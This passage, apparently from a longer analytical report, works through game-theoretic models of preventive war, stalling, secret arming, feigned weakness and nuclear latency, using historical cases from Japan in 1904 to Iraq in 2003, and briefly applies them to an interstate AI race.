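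In one of Dong's illustrations, accidents delay the second kind of state 45 per cent of the time. Suppose the growing state could expect 0.35 of the prize from a war now and 0.8 after the delay. With Dong's other figures, the rival attacks if it believes there is more than a 44 per cent chance that it faces a growing state. If its initial estimate is 20 per cent, a delay raises this to 36 per cent, so it waits and the growing state completes its rise in peace. If its initial estimate is 30 per cent, a delay raises this to 49 per cent and it attacks, even though the delay may have been accidental.

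Stalling therefore works only if the rival's starting suspicion is below about 26 per cent. Between 26 and 44 per cent, the disguise makes things worse. A rival that could recognise deliberate stalling would deter it by threatening to attack and would tolerate genuine accidents, but one that can't tell them apart attacks after any delay.

Stalling also becomes less believable with repetition. Suppose the growing state has a 20 per cent chance of completing its rise in each period, and the rival would notice if it did. If the rival's suspicion starts at 10 per cent, four delays raise it to 16, 26, 38 and then 53 per cent. A growing state would have had a 59 per cent chance of finishing by then. Stalling suits a side that needs a few months much better than one that needs ten years.

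Dong's example of success is China in 1915. Japan had made twenty-one demands that would have given it control over much of the Chinese government. The Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, pleaded poor health and got the Japanese to meet three times a week instead of every day. He also had his staff serve tea and cigarettes so elaborately that it took about an hour of each three-hour meeting. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats leaked the demands to Britain and the United States. In early May both countries asked Japan to drop the harshest group of demands, and Japan scaled back its terms.

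Russia was less successful with Japan in 1903, when it wanted time to finish its railway and reinforce its army in the Far East. It blamed its slow replies on the emperor's holiday, the empress's illness and the need to consult a viceroy. Its first counter-proposal took 52 days. Japan had reason to suspect Russia from the start, because Russia had broken a promise to withdraw its troops from Manchuria. After about four months Japan's leaders concluded that Russia was stalling, and in February 1904 they went to war.

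Two cases are too few to show how often stalling works, and Dong calls for a larger collection. Some historians attribute the 1915 outcome to inept Japanese diplomacy. The 1904 war also fits Fearon's explanation that Japan had to hide its strength, but Japan's leaders expected their odds to get worse too, so the two explanations are compatible.

### When the window is closing

Under the timing formula, by contrast, a side in Japan's position has to make any challenge at once. If its chance of winning is 0.6 now and will fall by 0.1 each period, a contest is worth 20 now, zero next period and less than zero after that.

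A side with a 0.35 chance of winning a contest has an expected result of −30, but contesting is still better than waiting if it expects to lose 40 through peaceful decline. Brands describes Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 in similar terms. American naval expansion was about to wipe out Japan's military advantages, and an oil embargo, though not meant to start a war, persuaded Japan's leaders that they would soon be unable to fight at all.

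Brands argues that a challenger is most dangerous when it has risen for years and then begins to fall behind, because its leaders have made promises they can no longer keep by waiting. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers*, Beckley (2023) examined fast-growing great powers that went through a long economic slowdown in the past 150 years and reports that none of them mellowed as a result.

That record is striking, but becoming more aggressive isn't the same as starting a war with a stronger rival. Responsible Statecraft (2022), reviewing Brands and Beckley's book on China, welcomed its attention to slowing growth but questioned its comparison with the years before 1914 and 1941. Relative decline also doesn't always lead to an attack. Russia fell behind Germany economically in the 1870s and 1880s but did not attack it.

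It is also hard to know whether a window of opportunity is closing. The Wire China's *Peak Confusion* (2024) points out that many analysts had called China's rise inevitable only five years before others began asking whether it had peaked. Small Wars Journal (July 2026) treated China as already past its peak, but also saw a temporary opening for Beijing because the conflict with Iran had used up American missiles and interceptors that would take years to replace. A more moderate Lowy Institute essay argues that delay still serves China well, but that slower growth and an ageing population limit how long it can wait, and that its opponents can use the time to coordinate their budgets and military access.

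A follower in AI may gain from waiting and then catching up quickly, but arriving too late could be disastrous. Game theorists have models for both pressures. In a preemption game, the advantage of being first pushes everyone to move earlier. In the contests that *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) describes, moving first means giving up the benefits of waiting, so players hold back until the penalty for being late becomes too large. A follower is closer to this second situation if it believes AI progress will stay gradual, and closer to a preemption game if it expects the leader's systems to start improving themselves next year.

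### A rival that reacts

The timing example used a fixed risk of being stopped, but that risk depends on how hard the stronger side chooses to try. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, suggests that the stronger side's motive to attack depends on how fast it expects to decline, how far behind it would end up, how likely a later war is, and whether it could win now with acceptable losses. Faster growth by the challenger strengthens most of these reasons to attack.

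Faster growth can therefore leave the weaker side worse off. If it gained 0.2 a period instead of 0.1 in the example, its best plan would be worth about 53, provided the risk stayed at 5 per cent. But if the faster growth alarmed its rival and pushed the risk above about 12 per cent, the weaker side would do better to grow slowly.

Stronger states react less often than this reasoning might suggest. The political scientist David Edelstein attributes this to how far ahead leaders look (Zeringue 2017, on Edelstein's book *Over the Horizon*). In the 1920s Britain was too absorbed in its immediate economic troubles to deal with the long-term threat from Germany. The German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, understood that early aggression would spoil Germany's long-term aims, so he reassured the country's neighbours until they eased the pressure of the Treaty of Versailles. Duan adds in *Power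 transition in process* (2025) that dominant states have trouble identifying future challengers, partly because a rising state may accommodate them at first.

This tolerance can end. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* notes that, on Edelstein's account, a rising power that starts to act assertively forces its rivals to think about the long term. A challenger also can't easily tell in advance how short-sighted its rival is. Albert Wolf, who reviewed Edelstein's book for the Modern War Institute, objected that it gives no way of measuring leaders' time horizons. Short-sightedness also protects a challenger only if the threat it poses is distant, and even a short-sighted politician may respond to an AI breakthrough expected before the next election.

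Avoidance thus needs growth, patience and a stronger side that doesn't react in time. The accounts differ most over the last of these.

| Account | Does the weaker side expect to grow? | How much does it value the future? | What can the stronger side do in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing formula | Yes, up to a ceiling | As much as δ allows | Stop it, with a fixed risk per period |
| Fearon and Powell's bargaining model | Yes, and its rival knows | Enough for later gains to matter | Attack if the shift is larger than the savings from peace |
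| Kim and Morrow | Yes, at a steady and predictable rate | As much as the present | Resist a challenge or give way, since war needs two willing sides |
| Dong | Perhaps, and its rival can't be sure | Enough to make stalling worthwhile | Attack if delays make it suspicious enough |
| Closing window | No, it expects to decline | Enough to fear what is coming | Wait, since time is on its side |

The bargaining model supports waiting the least, because the growth that makes waiting attractive also gives the rival a reason to attack. Kim and Morrow's model supports it much more, but only because a rising state in that model can't be forced into a war it doesn't want. Before relying on that result, a weaker side should check whether its rival could attack without waiting to be challenged.

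## Does hiding a build-up protect the weaker side?

A weaker side that fears a preventive attack might hide its build-up, but secrecy may not protect it. The stronger side can hardly attack to stop a power shift it knows nothing about, but if it knows it might be missing something, it can attack on suspicion alone. Secrecy then also endangers states that have nothing to hide.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, work out how these two effects balance. Unlike most of the earlier examples, which take the weaker side's growth as given, their model lets the weaker side choose whether to grow, and its rival may not find out.

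### Arming in secret

The weaker side first decides whether to arm, which would make it stronger in the next period at a cost k. Here k is the cost of the build-up, not a loss from war. The stronger side finds proof with probability pₛ if the weaker side arms, and never if it doesn't. The stronger side then either attacks, which stops any build-up, or makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the next period the two sides bargain again, and any new weapons bring the weaker side a larger share of the prize.

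E, the effect of arming, is the extra share the weapons would bring next period, discounted because it comes later. C is everything the two sides together would lose by fighting a preventive war.

If E is smaller than k, arming isn't worth the price. If E is larger than k but smaller than C, the weaker side can arm in full view, because a war to stop it would cost its rival more than the new weapons would. Secrecy matters only when E is larger than both. Peace then holds if

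(1 − pₛ)E ≤ k

The left-hand side is the weaker side's expected gain from arming against a rival that attacks only when it has proof. If this gain is no more than the price of arming, the weaker side doesn't arm and its rival has no reason to attack. When detection is certain, the gain is zero and peace always holds. Powell found that large, rapid power shifts cause war, but he was considering growth that the rising side can't control. When growth is a choice and everyone can see it, the threat of attack deters it.

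When detection is too poor to meet the condition, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the weaker side never armed, its rival would never attack without proof, and arming would then pay. If the weaker side always armed, its rival would always attack, and the money spent on arming would be wasted. Each side therefore has to keep the other guessing. The weaker side arms with probability

q = 1 / [pₛ + (1 − pₛ)E/C]

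and when no proof turns up, the stronger side keeps the peace with probability

r = k / [(1 − pₛ)E]

Suppose again that war now is worth 0.1 to the weaker side and 0.7 to the stronger, so fighting destroys 0.2 of the prize. New weapons would raise the weaker side's payoff from fighting from 0.1 to 0.5. If both sides weight the next period at 0.9, the effect of arming is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If arming costs 0.1, peace is secure once the chance of detection reaches about 72 per cent.

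If the chance of detection is only 50 per cent, the weaker side arms 71 per cent of the time. The stronger side finds proof and attacks in 36 per cent of cases. In the other 64 per cent it finds nothing, but it still attacks 44 per cent of the time because it knows its rival may well be arming. The total chance of war is 64 per cent, and about a fifth of these wars are against a weaker side that was not arming.

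| Chance of detection | Weaker side arms | Stronger side keeps the peace when it finds no proof | War | Share of wars against a side that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 28% | 72% | 44% |
| 25% | 63% | 37% | 69% | 34% |
| 50% | 71% | 56% | 64% | 20% |
| 70% | 81% | 93% | 60% | 2% |
| 75% | 0% | 100% | 0% | none |

Raising the chance of detection from zero to 70 per cent reduces the risk of war only from 72 to 60 per cent. The weaker side even arms more often, because its rival becomes more willing to take a lack of proof as a sign of innocence. When the chance of detection rises just past 72 per cent, the weaker side no longer gains from arming, and the risk of war drops to zero. On these figures, a weaker side that opened half its sites to inspectors might gain very little safety. It would have to open enough of them to remove the incentive to cheat.

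### What is secrecy worth?

In this example, the weaker side does no better on average by hiding its build-up than it would if its rival could see everything. If it doesn't arm, it gets 0.1 in each period whether or not its rival attacks, because the rival's offers only match what the weaker side could get by fighting. If it arms, it spends 0.1 and has a 28 per cent chance of completing the build-up, which would be worth 0.36. Its expected gain is therefore 0.1, the same as it spent.

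The stronger side bears the whole loss. It can expect 0.2 less than if it could watch its rival reliably, so it has good reason to spend money on intelligence or inspections.

Secrecy does help the weaker side against a rival that is too trusting. If the stronger side never attacked without proof, arming in secret would gain the weaker side 0.08 on average. The short-sighted leaders whom Edelstein describes might make that mistake. But if the rival attacks whether or not it finds proof, the weaker side loses the 0.1 it spent.

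Secrecy helps the weaker side more in Dong's model of stalling than in Debs and Monteiro's, because a rival's suspicion can stay low when most of the states it might be facing aren't growing. In Debs and Monteiro's model, every weaker state could choose to arm, and if rivals weren't worried, more would do so until rivals had reason to worry again. A government that wants to know whether secrecy will help it should therefore ask how many others in its position would be tempted to build up in secret too.

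### If the weaker side can bargain

The result depends partly on the stronger side's power to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. Such offers give the stronger side everything the two sides save by not fighting, so the weaker side would lose nothing from war except what it spent on arming.

If the two sides instead split those savings equally, peace in the first period gives the weaker side an extra 0.1. The weaker side now has more to lose if its rival catches it arming, and peace is secure once the chance of detection reaches 57 per cent instead of 72. But the rival also gets less from peace, so it will attack on weaker suspicion. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the weaker side arms 43 per cent of the time and war follows 40 per cent of the time. On average, the weaker side receives about 0.08 of the extra 0.1. It would get the full 0.1 if its rival could see that it wasn't arming,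 so secrecy leaves it slightly worse off in this case.

A long relationship can have the opposite effect. In the appendix to their article, Debs and Monteiro extend the game to an endless series of periods. The stronger side still makes the offers, but it can now give the weaker side a little extra in each period without proof of arming. Both sides know the arrangement will end if either breaks it. The weaker side needs a larger extra share when detection is poor, because cheating is then more tempting.

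Suppose weapons would permanently raise the weaker side's share of each period's prize by 0.1, and arming would cost 0.1 once. A war would destroy 0.2 of one period's prize and prevent the weaker side from arming for two periods. Both sides value each period 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the chance of detection is 80 per cent, an extra payment of 0.8 per cent of the prize per period is enough to keep the weaker side from arming. The payment must rise to 3.7 per cent if the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and to 6.2 per cent if it is 25 per cent.

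The stronger side would concede at most about 6.6 per cent, because beyond that it would prefer to attack. If the chance of detection falls to 10 per cent, the weaker side needs 7.8 per cent, so no deal is possible. A deal is also harder to reach if attacks have longer-lasting effects. If a war kept the weaker side from arming for ten periods instead of two, the stronger side would concede at most 2.6 per cent, which isn't enough even when the chance of detection is 50 per cent. Greater patience on both sides doesn't guarantee a deal either, because the weaker side may then demand more than the stronger side is willing to concede.

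So the ability to arm in secret can help the weaker side if its rival will make concessions to keep it from using that ability. The rival will do this only if it expects to deal with the weaker side for a long time and has no easy and lasting way to disarm it.

### Why weakness invites attack

In Debs and Monteiro's model, being very weak can put a state at greater risk of attack, even if it threatens nobody now. Without proof, the stronger side attacks once the probability that its rival is arming exceeds C/E, the cost of war divided by the effect of arming. This threshold tends to be low for a weak state. Such a state is easy to defeat, which lowers C, and it has so little power now that a new weapon could greatly improve its position, which raises E.

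In the main example, the stronger side will tolerate a suspicion of up to 56 per cent. If another state is weaker, so that a war against it would destroy only 0.12 of the prize while a new weapon would have an effect of 0.6, its rival will tolerate a suspicion of only 20 per cent. If arming still costs 0.1 and the chance of detection is still 50 per cent, this state arms only a third of the time. Yet it is attacked 72 per cent of the time, and about three fifths of the wars are mistaken.

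Effective attacks make such mistakes more common. The longer a strike would set the weaker side back, the less suspicion its rival needs before striking. The weaker side responds by arming less often, so a larger share of strikes hit states that weren't arming. In the repeated game above, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 66 per cent when a war prevents arming for two periods to 95 per cent when it prevents arming for ten.

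A weaker side can therefore make itself safer by increasing what a rival would lose by attacking it, even if it can't hope to win. It can also grow in ways that change the balance of power less. A government that wanted better AI for its hospitals and tax offices would have less to fear from a rival's suspicion than one that seemed likely to gain a usable military advantage.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their main example. The 1991 Gulf War had shown that Iraq's army was no match for American forces, so the United States could expect to win again with acceptable losses. Nuclear weapons would have made Iraq much harder to coerce. In the model, a state in America's position would attack on ambiguous evidence, and Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme.

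*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram, 2020) points to the danger of letting inspectors in as a reason Saddam Hussein didn't do more to prove his innocence. While looking for banned weapons, they would have recorded where Iraq kept its ordinary ones, and Iraq's enemies could have used that information. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had been more worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about American retaliation for keeping the inspectors out.

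Iraq thus wanted to look strong to Iran and harmless to the United States, and it couldn't easily do both. Debs and Monteiro's model has only one rival, so it leaves out a common reason for secrecy, which is to hide weakness from a neighbour. That secrecy may convince a distant power that the state is hiding a weapon.

Saddam also seems to have misjudged what the United States would do. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed inspections, American forces bombed its weapons facilities for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Saddam told his interviewer that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike. He was a prisoner at the time and may have had reasons to lie, but records of his private meetings before the war also show that he and his advisers expected air strikes. One adviser thought the Americans would avoid sending troops because of their experience in Somalia.

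The case fits the model imperfectly. According to the model, better detection should have made war less likely. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no active nuclear programme by the time the invasion began four months later. The American government may not have trusted them to find a well-hidden programme, so their failure to find one may have done little to reassure it. But many critics of the war think the government wanted to remove Saddam in any case.

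The model also excludes false evidence, since clear evidence of arming appears only if the weaker side is really arming. But in 2002 American officials presented Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme, although the tubes were for rockets. False evidence like this leaves an innocent state worse off than Debs and Monteiro's figures suggest. A state can't remove the risk by not arming if its rival might still find "proof".

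### Strikes short of war

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the stronger side can only go to war or make an offer. In practice, it could also bomb a single site, sabotage equipment or arm the weaker side's enemies. Schram calls such actions "hassling" when they are meant to slow a rival's growth so that the two sides can keep bargaining.

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a nuclear reactor. It disabled Syria's air defences with a cyberattack and bombed the reactor. Syria lost the reactor, but the two countries avoided a larger war. Schram (2021) argues in *Hassling* that limited attacks like this one can avert preventive wars, and examines this case along with American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. If the stronger side can keep a power shift small, it has less reason to go to war over it. But the Iraqi and Ukrainian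 cases show that years of such operations may only postpone a full invasion.

*Hassling as Money Burning* gives a different explanation of how limited conflict might keep the peace. If the fighting would continue even after a larger war, winning that war would be worth less, so the declining side has less to gain from starting one.

Hassling makes exposure less dangerous for a weaker side that hides its growth, but more likely to lead to some kind of attack. In the main example, the stronger side must see at least a 56 per cent chance of a hidden build-up to justify a war with losses of 0.2. If it could stop the build-up with a strike that brought losses of only 0.05, a 14 per cent chance would be enough. The weaker side would then be more likely to lose its laboratories, though less likely to lose its government.

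A rising state may also become too confident that its rival will stop at hassling. *When Deterrence Fails* models a case where the rival can see the rising state's growth, but the rising state doesn't know how good the rival is at hassling. The rising state chooses the size of its build-up, and the rival then hassles or goes to war.

In one of Schram's examples, the rising state starts with an even chance of winning a war. It would lose 0.4 by fighting, and its rival would lose 0.1. There is an 80 per cent chance that the rival is skilled at hassling and a 20 per cent chance that it is less skilled. A less skilled rival would go to war over any build-up larger than 0.625, while a skilled one would tolerate up to 0.675. The rising state could gain a little by building up to 0.675, but it would run a 20 per cent risk of war, so it does better to stay at 0.625. A skilled rival would then cancel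 0.35 of the build-up, leaving the rising state's chance of winning 0.275 higher than at the start. The rising state gets 0.395 of the prize on average, and there is no war.

Now suppose that the rising state's rival visibly gets better at hassling, whichever type it is. The limits rise to 0.65 and 0.825. If the rising state stays at the lower limit, a skilled rival will cancel its entire build-up, and the rising state can expect only 0.17. It can expect 0.24 at the higher limit, so it chooses that one, even though it now runs a 20 per cent risk of war.

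Neither side ends up better off than it was before the improvement. The rising state's expected share falls from 0.395 to 0.24, a skilled rival's falls from 0.45 to 0.40, and a less skilled rival's stays at 0.40. A weaker side in this position gambles with good reason, because its rival has made the cautious policy almost worthless.

Schram thinks Saddam may have gambled in a similar way. Desert Fox had shown that the United States could punish Iraq from the air, so when Saddam defied the inspectors, he may have expected more bombing and thought an invasion unlikely. Schram admits that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the Americans had been worse at precision bombing. Fear of Iran alone might have led him to keep the inspectors out.

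Improved hassling can also hurt the stronger side without causing war. If the stronger side's known abilities matter more and its secret ones matter less, the rising state can judge more accurately how far it can go. In another of Schram's examples, the rising state can therefore raise its build-up from 0.625 to 0.7 with no risk of war. Schram sees something similar in the Cold War. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan to secure a friendly government there, and the United States armed the rebels. Each superpower could expect the other to respond to such moves with limited measures.

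### Hiding strength before a fight

Besides hiding growth that it hasn't completed, the weaker side may hide strength that it already has, in case it soon has to fight. Fearon noted that Japan did this before its war with Russia in 1904. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2009) explains why a side might do this even when openly displaying its strength could win it concessions.

His main case is China's entry into the Korean War. In late September 1950, the American government was deciding whether its forces should pursue the defeated North Korean army across the 38th parallel and unify the country. China warned against crossing but did little to make the warning believable. It sent no large force across the border, did not visibly prepare Beijing for air raids, and delivered its messages through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. It even hinted that South Korean troops could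 cross the parallel if American troops didn't.

In late November the Americans estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. During the day they hid themselves, their animals and their equipment. If a unit had to march in daylight, every man had to stand still when an aircraft passed overhead, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive that he hoped would end the war by Christmas, and a massive Chinese counter-attack defeated it.

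Schelling found this secrecy hard to explain. If China wanted to protect its border, entering early and openly might have persuaded the Americans to stop halfway up the peninsula. Slantchev replies that it might also have led them to prepare for a larger war, and that American air power could have destroyed the Chinese armies on the road. A convincing threat could have given China a better settlement, but if the Americans had refused to settle, it could have left China fighting a worse war.

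In Slantchev's model one side, which may be strong or weak, makes a demand. Its rival can accept, fight at once, or mobilise extra forces and then fight. Suppose that a strong side has a 60 per cent chance of beating a rival that has not mobilised and a 35 per cent chance of beating one that has. For a weak side, the chances are 20 and 15 per cent. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and mobilising reduces the rival's by another 0.1. Mobilising is then worthwhile only if the rival thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its opponent is strong.

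Suppose the rival's initial estimate is 40 per cent. The strong side can demand 0.55 of the prize, which reveals its strength. The rival then accepts half the time and otherwise fights a war it has prepared for. The strong side can instead demand only 0.4, as a weak side would, and the rival will accept. Both demands are worth 0.4 to the strong side on average. In equilibrium, it hides its strength half the time, just often enough to leave the rival unsure whether to mobilise after a modest demand.

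In that example a modest demand leads to peace. Slantchev also considers a strong side that would rather fight even a prepared enemy than accept modest terms. Such a side will pretend to be weak only if its rival might refuse those terms and end up at war unprepared. This second case is closer to what happened in Korea.

A strong side may hide its strength less often when surprise would be more useful. If its chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 0.6 to 0.75, it hides its strength only a quarter of the time instead of half. The rival has more to fear from being caught unprepared, so it mobilises on weaker suspicion, which makes a disguise harder to maintain. A weaker side planning a surprise should therefore consider how easily its rival could take precautions, as well as how much damage the surprise would do.

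Slantchev grants that by the time Mao Zedong decided to intervene in Korea, the United States may have been too committed to unifying the country for anything short of open Soviet support to deter it. If so, China gave up very little by hiding its army. It also had to hide the army for only weeks, and the troops already existed. A state hiding an unfinished weapons programme may have to do so for years, without an army ready to use if its rival finds out.

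Secret alliances involve the same trade-off. A secret promise from an ally can't discourage an attack, but if war comes, the attacker will face more opponents than it prepared for. A weaker side that mainly wants to avoid war should usually announce the alliance. If it thinks war is coming anyway, it has a better reason to keep the alliance secret.

Concealment can also mislead the side that practises it. If its rival becomes bolder, the concealing side may assume the rival has fallen for the deception, when in fact the rival has strengths of its own. In Slantchev's account, both sides can then go to war expecting to do well, because neither has reason to take the other's confidence seriously.

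## How have weaker states fared when they waited, hid or fought?

Weaker states win wars more often than their size suggests. They have rarely kept a nuclear weapons programme hidden until it produced a bomb, and have done better when a stronger state protected them. China, the best-known example of waiting, grew enormously while avoiding confrontation with the United States. A government can't simply use this record to estimate its own odds, because states choose strategies to suit their circumstances.

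### Fighting a stronger side

*How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) found that the weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of wars between very unequal opponents from 1800 to 1998. It measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counted if the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful. By this measure, the United States had about fifty times North Vietnam's power in 1965.

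Arreguín-Toft thinks the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces to destroy its ability to fight. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, such as the systematic killing of civilians. If a small army meets an invader in open battle, the invader can use its full strength. Guerrillas who avoid battle make that strength harder to use, and the invader's public or elite may give up as the war drags on.

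The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which they used different approaches. Wars lasted 2.7 years on average when the approaches matched and 4.9 years when they differed.

Guerrilla war was not the usual route to victory, despite these percentages. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book lists 151 wars in which both sides used the same approach and only 22 in which they used different ones. The weaker side won about 35 of the 151 and 14 of the 22, so most of its victories came in wars that should have favoured its opponent. Adrien Schu, who reviewed the book for the French Ministry of Defence in 2013, points out that weaker sides also became more successful in same-approach wars. They won 7 per cent of them between 1800 and 1849 and 32 per cent between 1950 and 2003, so something other than the choice of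 strategy must have been helping them.

Greater resolve may explain why some weaker sides won. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because only the weaker side is fighting for survival. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa in 1899. But Schu notes that, by Arreguín-Toft's own account, the United States had beaten the Vietnamese communists militarily by 1969 and still gave up. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces turned to barbarism against the guerrillas, which should have brought victory according to Arreguín-Toft's theory, but they eventually withdrew.

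Arreguín-Toft also counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That makes sense if the weaker side only wants to survive, but exaggerates its success if it wants to gain something. Even guerrillas who win can suffer terrible losses, because they leave their homes and families within the enemy's reach. Boer commanders in South Africa debated whether to surrender in 1900, and finally chose guerrilla war because they trusted the British to behave civilly. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children later died in British concentration camps.

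Arreguín-Toft's theory treats the stronger side as the attacker, but weaker states start wars too. In *Asymmetric Conflicts* (1994), the political scientist T. V. Paul studied wars begun by states with no more than about half their opponent's power. Arreguín-Toft reports that Paul counted twenty between 394 BC and 1993. Paul argued that such states attack when they think a short war for limited aims will be enough, and that they are more likely to do so if they have a temporary advantage in weapons, a great power's support, or insecure or militaristic leaders.

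The results in Paul's six main cases were mixed. Japan defeated Russia in 1904–05, and China fought to a stalemate in Korea. Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel went badly after early successes, but Egypt later recovered the Sinai through negotiation. Pakistan gained nothing from its attack on India in 1965, Argentina held the Falkland Islands for less than three months in 1982, and Japan's war against the United States left Japan in ruins. The attackers generally did well only when the stronger side was willing to stop. Russia faced a revolution at home in 1905, whereas the United States insisted on unconditional surrender after Pearl Harbor.

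### Refusing a stronger side's demands

Weaker states also often refuse powerful opponents' demands. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The targets complied fully in 41 per cent of them. Threatening states that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in 6 of 33 cases against targets without them.

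In an earlier article, *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser attributed such failures to the target's fear of further demands. Suppose a powerful state demands a province worth 10 to its neighbour, and the neighbour would lose 30 in a war. The neighbour should give way if this will be the last demand. But if it expects that giving way will encourage later demands and lose it another 25, it would lose 35 in all by conceding, so fighting is better.

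The powerful state could prevent this war by demanding less or by offering compensation worth more than 5. But it doesn't know how much its neighbour fears later demands, and the neighbour has an incentive to exaggerate. Sechser argues that strong challengers are especially likely to underestimate this fear and offer too little. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that greater power also makes a state's promises of restraint less believable, even as it makes its threats more so.

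Sechser's example is Finland, which refused Stalin's territorial demands in 1939 even though he offered a larger but less valuable area farther north in exchange. Finland lost about a tenth of its territory in the war that followed, more than Stalin had first asked for, but it remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet demands for military bases in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the next year. Finland's fear of further demands was therefore reasonable, although Finland was also harder to conquer than the Baltic states.

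A state that refuses a demand can still lose. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out. Sechser's percentages measure how often threats fail to secure compliance, but not whether the target was wise to resist.

### Hiding and sheltering

The best evidence on secret build-ups comes from nuclear weapons programs. The political scientist Vipin Narang studied 29 states that pursued the bomb or explored the possibility, and sorted their strategies into four main types. According to Shaw's (2022) review of Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*, a state's choice of strategy depends on conditions such as whether it faces a serious threat, has a powerful ally, has domestic consensus on wanting a bomb, and could withstand an attempt to stop it.

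| Strategy | What the state does | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Develops some of the means to build a bomb but stops short | Japan, Sweden, Brazil | Most never built one, though a few later changed strategy |
| Sprinting | Builds a bomb as fast as it can | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Every sprinter succeeded |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds a bomb while a great power protects it | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | All three succeeded |
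| Hiding | Builds a bomb in secret | Iraq, Libya, Syria, South Africa | One of ten succeeded |

Of the ten states that tried to hide their nuclear weapons programmes, only South Africa succeeded, according to another review of *Seeking the Bomb* (Switzer, 2024). But the other nine didn't all fail for the same reason. Secrecy kept Pakistan's programme going in the 1970s until the country found a protector in the United States, which tolerated the programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan completed the programme that decade.

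American pressure stopped the nuclear weapons programmes of Taiwan and South Korea, and Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's reactor. Libya's programme failed as much because of incompetence as detection. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a warhead design from a Pakistani smuggling network, but its engineers never got the equipment to work. Its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, offered to give up the programme in 1999 and did so in 2003.

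Secrecy also slows a programme, because a state that hides has to keep its sites small and scattered. The delay gives foreign intelligence agencies more years to find the sites. Under the timing formula, hiding may therefore lower the risk of discovery in any one year but raise it over the whole programme.

The success rates of sprinting and hiding don't show that Syria should have sprinted, because states sprint when they think nobody can stop them and hide when somebody probably can. The record of sheltered pursuit is more useful, because Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were all vulnerable. But each needed a great power that cared more about something else than about stopping it. China, for example, preferred a nuclear North Korea to the collapse of a neighbour that separated it from American forces.

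Switzer thinks Narang's theory works better as a rule of thumb than as a testable model. For instance, one of its criteria is whether a state has a formal alliance, but what matters is whether the state believes its ally will help.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A state building a nuclear bomb has good reason to fear attack. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars already under way. Before the 2025 strikes on Iran, Good Authority listed only two peacetime attacks, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

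Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, also include cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. They find that attacks are more likely if the two states have fought before, if their foreign policies conflict, and if the state seeking a bomb is highly autocratic. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did little to discourage attackers. A weaker side should therefore be wary of assuming that an ordinary threat of retaliation will protect an unfinished programme.

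But an attack may not end a nuclear programme. According to the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a precise strike can halt the work for a time but also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. The target may even try harder afterwards, especially if it already has advanced nuclear capabilities.

### Bargaining with an unfinished capability

A state can sometimes benefit from the possibility that it will build a weapon. According to Shaw, whenever Japan's region becomes more dangerous, its leaders hint that they might go nuclear, and the United States responds by reaffirming its promise to defend Japan. West Germany used American worries about a German bomb to gain a share of control over American nuclear weapons on its soil.

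Tristan Volpe examines this kind of bargaining in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), where latency means the technical capacity to build a bomb. He compares Japan and West Germany with North Korea and Iran. Each had to convince the other side that it would build a bomb if it got nothing and that it wouldn't if it got what it wanted. A state with only a research reactor can't make much of a threat, while one that could finish a bomb in weeks has trouble making the promise believable, because it could take the concessions and build one anyway. Volpe finds that a state's bargaining position is best between these extremes, around the point where it is gaining the ability to make the nuclear material for a weapon.

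This is another version of the commitment problem. A weaker side that wants a deal may do better to negotiate before its programme is too advanced, even though its threat will be stronger later.

### China's long wait

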